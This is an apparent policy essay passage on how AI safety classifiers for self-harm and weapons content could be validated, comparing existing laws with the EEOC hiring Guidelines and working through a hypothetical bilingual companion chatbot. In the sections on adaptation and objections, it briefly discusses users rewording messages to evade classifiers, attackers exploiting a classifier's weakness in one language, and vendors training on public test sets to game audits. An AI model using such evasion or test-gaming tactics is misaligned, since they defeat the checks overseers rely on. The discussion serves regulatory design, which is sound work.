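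Age checks are easier to test than most safety classifiers because documents can usually establish a person's age. A tester can recruit people of known ages from different ethnic groups, run the check, and count how many children in each group pass as adults. The resulting miss rate doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. But the criterion is age rather than injury, so the test doesn't show how many children reached the material another way or whether those who were kept out were better off.

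The Online Safety Act has a stricter rule for tools that detect terrorism content and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can order a service to use such a tool only if the tool has been accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. The government approves those standards on Ofcom's advice. In December 2024, Ofcom proposed that assessors audit how a developer built and tested its tool, possibly with independent performance tests.

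This accreditation rule is the most like validation of all these rules, because somebody has to produce evidence before the regulator can rely on the tool. But it only limits what Ofcom can impose, so a platform that chooses its own classifier doesn't need accreditation for it. Testing would also compare the tool's results with labeled material, which is a reasonable standard for known images of abuse but a weaker one for terrorism content, because news reports and propaganda can use the same footage.

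### State laws in the US

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

Starting July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The law requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't list any. They could use a clinical questionnaire, but psychologists designed these for people answering set questions, not for a classifier reading an ordinary chat.

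The number of referrals is a count of flags, so two companies that report the same number can have very different miss rates. A rise from one year to the next could mean more distress, more users or a lower threshold for flagging. The law doesn't require companies to report misses, false alarms, later injuries or differences between groups.

The law lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for the larger of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. These lawsuits could uncover chat logs and medical records that routine reports don't contain, but the cases would be a small and unrepresentative sample.

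Other states regulate AI in employment without relying on a published ratio. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice of certain uses of AI and has banned discriminatory uses in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Colorado's AI Act, as Sharma and Molamohammadi described it in April 2026, places duties on both the developer and the company using the tool, and requires notice to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering a discriminatory outcome.

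Dividing the duties between developer and deployer makes sense for safety classifiers. New York City puts all the duties on the employer, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a vendor can refuse to help with an audit by citing trade secrets. A small platform that downloads someone else's classifier would be in the same position. An auditor needs information about the users and the threshold from the platform, and about the training data from the developer.

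### How the rules compare

| Rule | What is measured | Against what truth | For which groups | Consequence of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Selection rates, or shares scoring above the median | None | Sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations | None under this law |
| EU, moderation | Accuracy and possible error | Left open | Official EU languages, for the largest platforms | No fixed limit, but platforms must reduce serious risks |
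| UK, age checks | Accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness | A person's real age | No fixed list | The provider may have to improve or replace the check |
| UK, detection tools | Accuracy against a minimum standard | Labeled terrorism or abuse material | No list in the Act | Ofcom can't order a service to use the tool |
| California, companion chatbots | Crisis referrals | None | None | No limit on the result, but injured people can sue over violations |

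None of these rules requires a company to compare its classifier's decisions with recorded injuries or losses. The two British rules require the strongest evidence, and both apply where it is fairly easy to establish whether a decision was correct. New York City has the most exact formula, probably because companies can calculate a selection rate without knowing whether their decisions were correct. Legislators seem, understandably, to have required what companies could easily count, but as a result the record contains almost nothing about misses.

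### What compliance records are evidence of

A published audit shows that an employer commissioned some calculations, and a detailed audit can reveal a disparity worth investigating. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers still can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Researchers don't know which employers use the tools, and the city didn't collect impact ratios from before the law took effect.

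A law on safety classifiers could avoid the first problem by making every operator above a certain size file a short declaration, even if it believes it is exempt. The operator would list the classifiers it uses and explain why it left any out. The duty shouldn't depend on how much weight the classifier has in a decision. Otherwise, an operator could avoid it by having a moderator approve each removal in a few seconds and calling the classifier advisory.

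Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a central public collection in a standard, machine-readable format, and that old versions of the audits stay available. They also want each audit to identify the version of the tool. Identifying the version matters even more for classifiers, because an operator may change a threshold many times between yearly audits. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that existing rules don't make clear which updates require a new assessment.

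Better records would still not measure safety. Suppose a platform raises its classifier's threshold, and the share of its removals that users successfully appeal falls from 5% to 2%. Its next report will show an improvement, even though the classifier now misses more threats. To find out whether anyone was hurt as a result, a researcher would need police or hospital records.

Regulators also need to check their own work. The Comptroller's method was to have somebody else review cases that the agency had already reviewed. A regulator of safety classifiers could do this every year with a random sample of the reports it has accepted, and publish how many problems it missed.

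## The Guidelines' clauses applied to a safety classifier

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot with 800,000 weekly users who write in English and 200,000 who write in Spanish. It buys a self-harm classifier from a vendor. When a conversation scores above a threshold, the chatbot shows a banner with helplines. The company is also considering two stronger responses: sending the conversation to a human reviewer and blocking the chatbot from replying.

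If these users resemble ChatGPT's, OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% implies that 1,500 of them show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent each week, 1,200 in English and 300 in Spanish.

The company is hypothetical. No existing law imposes the rules proposed for it here, which illustrate how the Guidelines' clauses might work for classifiers.

| Employment clause | Classifier counterpart | Fit |
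|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact triggers validation (3A) | Relying on a classifier as a safeguard triggers validation | Poor, needs a new trigger |
| Job analysis (14A) | Analysis of harms | Good |
| Test scores kept out of the criterion (14B) | Flags kept out of labels and injury records | Good for labels, harder for injuries |
| Evidence must support the method of use (5G) | Separate evidence for a banner, a review and a block | Good |
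| Reasonable passing scores (5H) | Thresholds based on the cost of each error | Partial |
| Search for alternatives (3B) | Search for an equally accurate but less harmful classifier | Good, but needs a time limit |
| Borrowed and pooled studies (7 and 8) | Studies from similar chatbots | Partial |
| Interim use (5J) | Launch with a study under way | Partial, because withdrawal can also do harm |
| No reliance on reputation (9) | The same | Very good |

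### What should trigger the duty

Suppose the classifier misses 90% of at-risk users in both languages, or 1,080 English speakers and 270 Spanish speakers a week. Because the miss rates are identical, a rule that applies only when groups differ would never require a review of the classifier. Employment law can tolerate that gap because its purpose is to prevent discrimination, but a safety rule has a different purpose.

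A better rule would require validation from any company that relied on a classifier as a safeguard and had more than a certain number of users. The Guidelines give lighter duties to employers with 100 or fewer employees, but headcount is the wrong measure here because ten people can run a chatbot for a million users. A gap between languages would still be a reason for a further investigation like the fairness study.

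The EEOC's text lets employers with many applicants keep impact records for only a sample of them, if the sample is suitable and large enough. Sampling would also work well for a chatbot, so the company wouldn't have to keep every conversation.

Under the "bottom line" clause, the company could argue that nobody should examine the classifier alone if the whole system treats people well, since a miss does little damage when the chatbot recommends a helpline anyway. That is a fair argument, but chatbots don't always recommend one. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI models on 718 conversations with simulated users in distress. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still left out at least one step toward help that clinicians had specified. In most of these conversations the model offered some route to human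 help, but in 5.5% it offered none.

The banner is useful in exactly those conversations, so the company should test both the whole system and the classifier on its own, especially since the company may replace the chatbot and keep the classifier.

### Harms instead of jobs

The counterpart of a job analysis is a list of the harms the classifier should help prevent. For each harm, the company would state who is at risk, how the danger appears in conversation, what response might help, and who would record an injury.

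The 23 categories in Rein and colleagues' work would be a good starting point. They include suicidal thoughts and planning, the period after an attempt, self-injury without suicidal intent, psychosis and eating disorders. Rein and colleagues also distinguish between open and indirect expressions of distress. But all their conversations are in English, and a translation would probably miss how Spanish speakers hint at suicide, so the company would need Spanish-speaking clinicians to write new cases.

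The company also has to define a correct flag before it calculates any error rate. Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fiction centered on suicide, and according to Anthropic's published protocol, its detection systems also look for users who want to help somebody else. Showing the banner to a novelist is correct under that policy, but it counts as a false alarm if the company claims that its classifier predicts who will get hurt.

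Some harms are worse than others, so a single miss rate can be misleading. In their example about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took four levels of severity from a clinical scale and, with help from experts, gave them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One failure at the top level therefore counts as much as ten at the second-lowest. The company could weight its classifier's misses in a similar way, but it should also publish the unweighted counts, because the weights are a matter of judgment.

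### Keeping the criterion blind

Clinicians who label conversations for the study shouldn't see the classifier's score or the banner, since the banner would reveal that the classifier had flagged the conversation.

Injury records are harder to protect from bias, because the response to a flag can change what gets recorded. Suppose the classifier is useless, and 5% of both flagged and unflagged users injure themselves. Reviewers persuade many flagged users to get treatment, so hospital records include 80% of flagged users' injuries but only 40% of everyone else's. The records will show injuries for 4% of flagged users and 2% of the others, and the classifier will seem to identify people at double the risk. A follow-up survey that asked both groups the same questions would reduce this bias.

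Simulated users also avoid the problem, because their intended risk doesn't depend on any classifier's output. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a 2026 validation study, gave each simulated user one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate. Six clinicians then rated 90 of the users' conversations with chatbots. However, the intended risk comes from a script and doesn't measure real injuries.

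### Evidence for each response

A study that supports one response may not support another. The table shows how the classifier might perform at three thresholds.

| Response | At-risk users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1,200 (80%) | 10,000 (1%) | 11% |
| Human review | 975 (65%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 49% |
| Blocking | 600 (40%) | 200 (0.02%) | 75% |

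An unneeded banner is a small nuisance, so 11% may be good enough. Human review at the middle threshold would require about eight full-time staff if each conversation took ten minutes. Strangers would also read the private messages of 1,000 people a week who weren't at risk.

The case for blocking is the weakest, even though its flags are the most accurate. If every flag were correct, the company would still have shown only that it can identify people in distress, not that cutting them off helps them. Rein and colleagues argue that refusal is the wrong response to someone in crisis, who needs support. The company would need evidence of how blocking affects people, perhaps from a trial comparing it with a supportive reply.

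Some companies already add checks to stronger responses. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can notify a person an adult user has chosen in advance. According to OpenAI's Japanese announcement, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), automated systems and trained reviewers both help detect a serious concern before a notification goes out.

The later steps need testing too. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone in crisis may find Trusted Contact hard to set up. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a failure at the alert stage. A study of the classifier alone could miss both problems.

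### Thresholds and alternatives

The Guidelines tie a passing score to the proficiency an employer normally expects. A classifier has no such standard, but the company can work from the cost of each error. It should respond when the probability that a user is at risk exceeds:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the company considers a miss 50 times as bad as an unneeded banner, it should show the banner whenever the probability is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If it considers an unneeded block half as bad as a miss, it should block only when the probability is above 33%. These ratios are value judgments, and the company should state them so that others can disagree.

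The formula uses probabilities, but the same raw classifier score may correspond to different probabilities in the two languages. Suppose a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 2% risk in English but 6% in Spanish. With a single cutoff of 0.5, the company would withhold the banner from some Spanish speakers who are at greater risk than some English speakers who see it. The company should check what risk the scores correspond to in each language and set the cutoffs accordingly.

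The duty to look for alternatives transfers well. Imagine that another vendor sells a classifier with these results:

| | English missed | Spanish missed | Total missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 216 of 1,200 (18%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 351 |
| Alternative | 252 of 1,200 (21%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 336 |

The two classifiers are about equally accurate overall, and the alternative has a much smaller gap, so a rule modeled on section 3B would favor it. But the alternative misses 36 more English speakers a week. Before switching, the company could ask its current vendor to improve the Spanish version, which might help Spanish speakers without hurting English speakers.

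"Less harmful" could also mean fewer false alarms or less reading of private messages. Watkins and colleagues explain that a bank that finds a less discriminatory lending model must adopt it and then reassess it from the beginning. Applied to classifiers, this search might never end because new ones appear so often. A yearly search would be more practical, with an extra one if somebody presents good evidence for a specific alternative.

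### Borrowed evidence, interim use and reputation

Under a rule like section 7, a company that wanted to rely on the vendor's study of another chatbot would have to show that the two products had similar users, languages, kinds of conversation and thresholds, and that the study tested the same version of the classifier. A study of an English-language homework chatbot would provide very little evidence of how well the classifier works on a Spanish-language companion chatbot.

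The test by Rein and colleagues shows how limited a borrowed study can be. The company could run its classifier on the public half of the set, about 359 conversations. If the classifier missed 36, its miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. But every simulated user is in distress, so the company could not measure a false-positive rate. Almost all the multi-turn conversations have just three user messages, whereas people may talk to a companion for months.

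Pooling cases across companies is more promising. Suppose an independent body, with users' consent, can link 12 injured Spanish-speaking users a year to one company's records, and finds that the classifier missed 3 of them. The miss rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 53%. If ten similar companies pooled their cases and the classifier had missed 30 of 120, the interval would narrow to about 18% to 33%.

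The Guidelines' clause on interim use would let the company launch the classifier while an outcome study was under way, if it had good evidence from labeled cases in both languages, a finishing date for the study and enough data to complete it. Interim use should cover only the banner, since a mistaken block does more damage than a mistaken banner.

An employer whose study fails can usually drop the test and choose people some other way. But if the company switched off its classifier, at-risk users might get no banner. A failed study should therefore oblige the company to repair or replace the classifier by a deadline, and to stop advertising it as effective in the meantime.

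The ban on accepting reputation as proof of validity could apply to a safety classifier almost unchanged. In its protocol, Anthropic describes its approach as "evidence-based" and says its detection systems are regularly evaluated, but it gives no miss rate. It has published figures for its chatbot's replies. In tests without its usual system prompt, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. Those results are useful, but they don't measure the classifier that triggers the banner, so under a rule like section 9, neither they nor Anthropic's description would count as validation of it.

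### Vendor or deployer

Existing law places responsibility mainly on the company that deploys the system. The Guidelines hold an employer responsible for a test it buys, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) puts its duties on the operator that makes a companion chatbot available to users. The bill doesn't mention classifier vendors.

This is a sensible starting point because the deployer chooses the threshold and the response, and sees the traffic. But the deployer may be unable to fix what it is responsible for. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe this problem in hiring, where the employer has the legal duty to correct a biased system but only the vendor can change the model. They add that the combination may fail even though each part seems fine by itself. In the company's case, a translation tool might turn a Spanish idiom for suicide into bland English, which the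 classifier would correctly score as harmless.

Under section 10 of the Guidelines, an employment agency that designs a test for a client must follow the standards itself, even if the client never requested validation or wanted something less rigorous. A similar rule could require a classifier vendor to supply error rates for each language, describe its test data and warn customers before an update. The deployer would be responsible for the performance of the complete system.

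Contracts could settle much of the rest. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that contracts specify who corrects each kind of fault, how quickly and at whose expense. They also recommend logging the version and threshold behind each decision. Without that log, the company couldn't tell whether a rise in misses in Spanish came from the vendor's update or from its own settings.

### Where the analogy breaks down

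**People adapt to a classifier.** Applicants can practice for a test but seldom take it hundreds of times, whereas chatbot users can reword a message in seconds. Someone who dislikes the banner may learn which words to avoid. Suppose a fifth of at-risk users do this, and the classifier's detection rate for them falls from 80% to 30%. Its detection rate across all at-risk users then drops to 70%, although nobody has changed the classifier. People who want help with a weapon will try much harder to avoid detection, so validation for misuse classifiers has to include repeated attempts to evade them.

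**Models and traffic change within months.** The Guidelines set no fixed expiry date for a validity study, which would be too loose for a safety classifier. The company should retest whenever there is a new version, threshold, language or underlying chatbot, and also after a set time, because the way people talk changes gradually. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing hiring systems at least quarterly and after vendor updates. The company should also run every version on the same fixed set of cases so that it can compare the results.

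An outcome study might take a year, by which time the vendor may have replaced the classifier. But the company can run a new classifier on last year's conversations and compare its flags with known injuries, whereas an employer can't easily give a new test to everyone who applied last year. The comparison is imperfect because a different classifier would have led to different responses, and perhaps different conversations.

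**The worst harms may be too rare to measure how often the classifier misses them.** At a rate of 0.01% a year, about 20 of the company's 200,000 Spanish-speaking users would die by suicide each year, too few to give a useful estimate of the miss rate. Biological attacks are far rarer.

A rejected job applicant knows the outcome and can file a charge, but a user whom the classifier misses sees an ordinary conversation, and the user's family may learn about the chats only after a death, if at all. California's law lets people sue if a violation injures them, but a company could maintain the required protocol, miss half of its at-risk users and argue that it had broken no rule. A regulator would therefore need to inspect classifiers without waiting for complaints.

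### Objections and replies

The cost of validation would burden smaller companies most. Suppose a company tests 600 harmful and 600 harmless cases in each of two languages, and three clinicians spend ten minutes on each case. That comes to 1,200 hours, or $120,000 at $100 an hour, before any outcome study. A company with a million users can probably afford this, but a hobbyist can't. The rule could exempt very small services and let a vendor's customers share the cost. Legislators may still hesitate. An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required operators to get regular third-party audits and publish summaries, according to the State Assembly's analysis, but the enacted law doesn't include this requirement.

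Publishing error rates could also help attackers. This is a serious concern for weapons, because attackers who read that a classifier was weak in Spanish would know to use Spanish. It matters less for self-harm, where most users aren't looking for a way past the safeguard. The Guidelines let employers keep their tests secure while still giving agencies the evidence. A classifier rule could similarly keep test cases and thresholds confidential for every harm, publish miss rates by language for self-harm, and give those for weapons only to the regulator.

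The privacy objection is harder to answer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to analyze conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to detect suicidal thoughts. A validation study would require keeping more such data, and a file linking chats to hospital visits would be extremely sensitive. Grouping users by language would at least avoid collecting data on race. To study injuries, an independent body could match volunteers' chats with their hospital records and delete the file after a set period, though relying on volunteers would make the evidence somewhat weaker.

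Companies will also try to improve whatever number an auditor checks. A vendor might train its classifier on a public test set, for example. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private for this reason, and a regulator could do the same and replace some cases every year. Outcome data would be harder to manipulate, but an operator could still make it difficult for dissatisfied users to join the study. The best protection is probably to use several measures and let the regulator choose some of them without notice.

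A rule that penalized only misses would encourage over-blocking, because a classifier that flags everyone misses nobody. Suppose the company lowers its banner threshold to catch 90% of at-risk users instead of 80%, and this raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. The company would reach 150 more at-risk people and show about 40,000 more unneeded banners a week. That might be worthwhile for a banner, though users may start to ignore one they see too often, but the same increase in false positives would be indefensible if the company were blocking users. The rule should therefore set a strict limit on false positives for any response that cuts off users' access.

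### A graded rule or a uniform one

A uniform rule requiring outcome evidence for every classifier would be simple, but an operator could never meet it for biological weapons and might have to switch off a useful safeguard. Every operator could comply with a uniform rule that accepted labeled cases instead, but operators would then not have to check self-harm and fraud classifiers against injuries and losses that are already recorded.

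A graded rule would set the kind of evidence according to how common the harm is:

| | Frequent harms | Rare and severe harms |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Non-fatal self-harm, payment fraud | Biological weapons |
| Main evidence | Linked injury or loss records, or harm rates after a staggered rollout | Expert-written cases, attempts to evade the classifier, trials with harmless tasks |
| Kind of validity | Criterion-related | Content and construct |
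| Main weakness | Incomplete records and slow results | No direct measure of harm |

A regulator could require outcome evidence wherever operators could link about 100 cases within two years by pooling their data. That is enough to estimate a miss rate to within about 10 percentage points. Some cutoff is necessary, though the exact number is arbitrary, and the regulator should apply it to each type of harm instead of letting operators decide which of their harms are rare.

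For rare harms, the rule would have to depart from the Guidelines by accepting content evidence about users' intentions and construct evidence without a criterion-related study. The nearest substitute for such a study, a trial with harmless tasks, is clearly weaker. The rule could partly compensate by adding a safety margin. Yu and colleagues note that engineers routinely do this, and suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the real risk. If a weapons classifier missed 5% of test cases, its operator might have to plan for 10%. Nobody knows the right multiplier, so the regulator would have to choose one cautiously and revise it.

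Under this rule, the company could launch its banner with clinician-written cases in both languages, provided it joined a pooled study of non-fatal self-harm. It wouldn't have to estimate a miss rate for suicide deaths, and it couldn't block conversations until it had evidence that blocking them helped.

A graded rule is more complicated than a uniform one, and companies would lobby over which harms count as rare. They would also have less reason to collect data if reaching 100 linked cases led to a stricter standard. The regulator could reduce this problem by counting cases itself from hospital, bank and police records. A graded rule still seems better, because it requires outcome evidence where operators can get it without forcing them to abandon safeguards where they can't.
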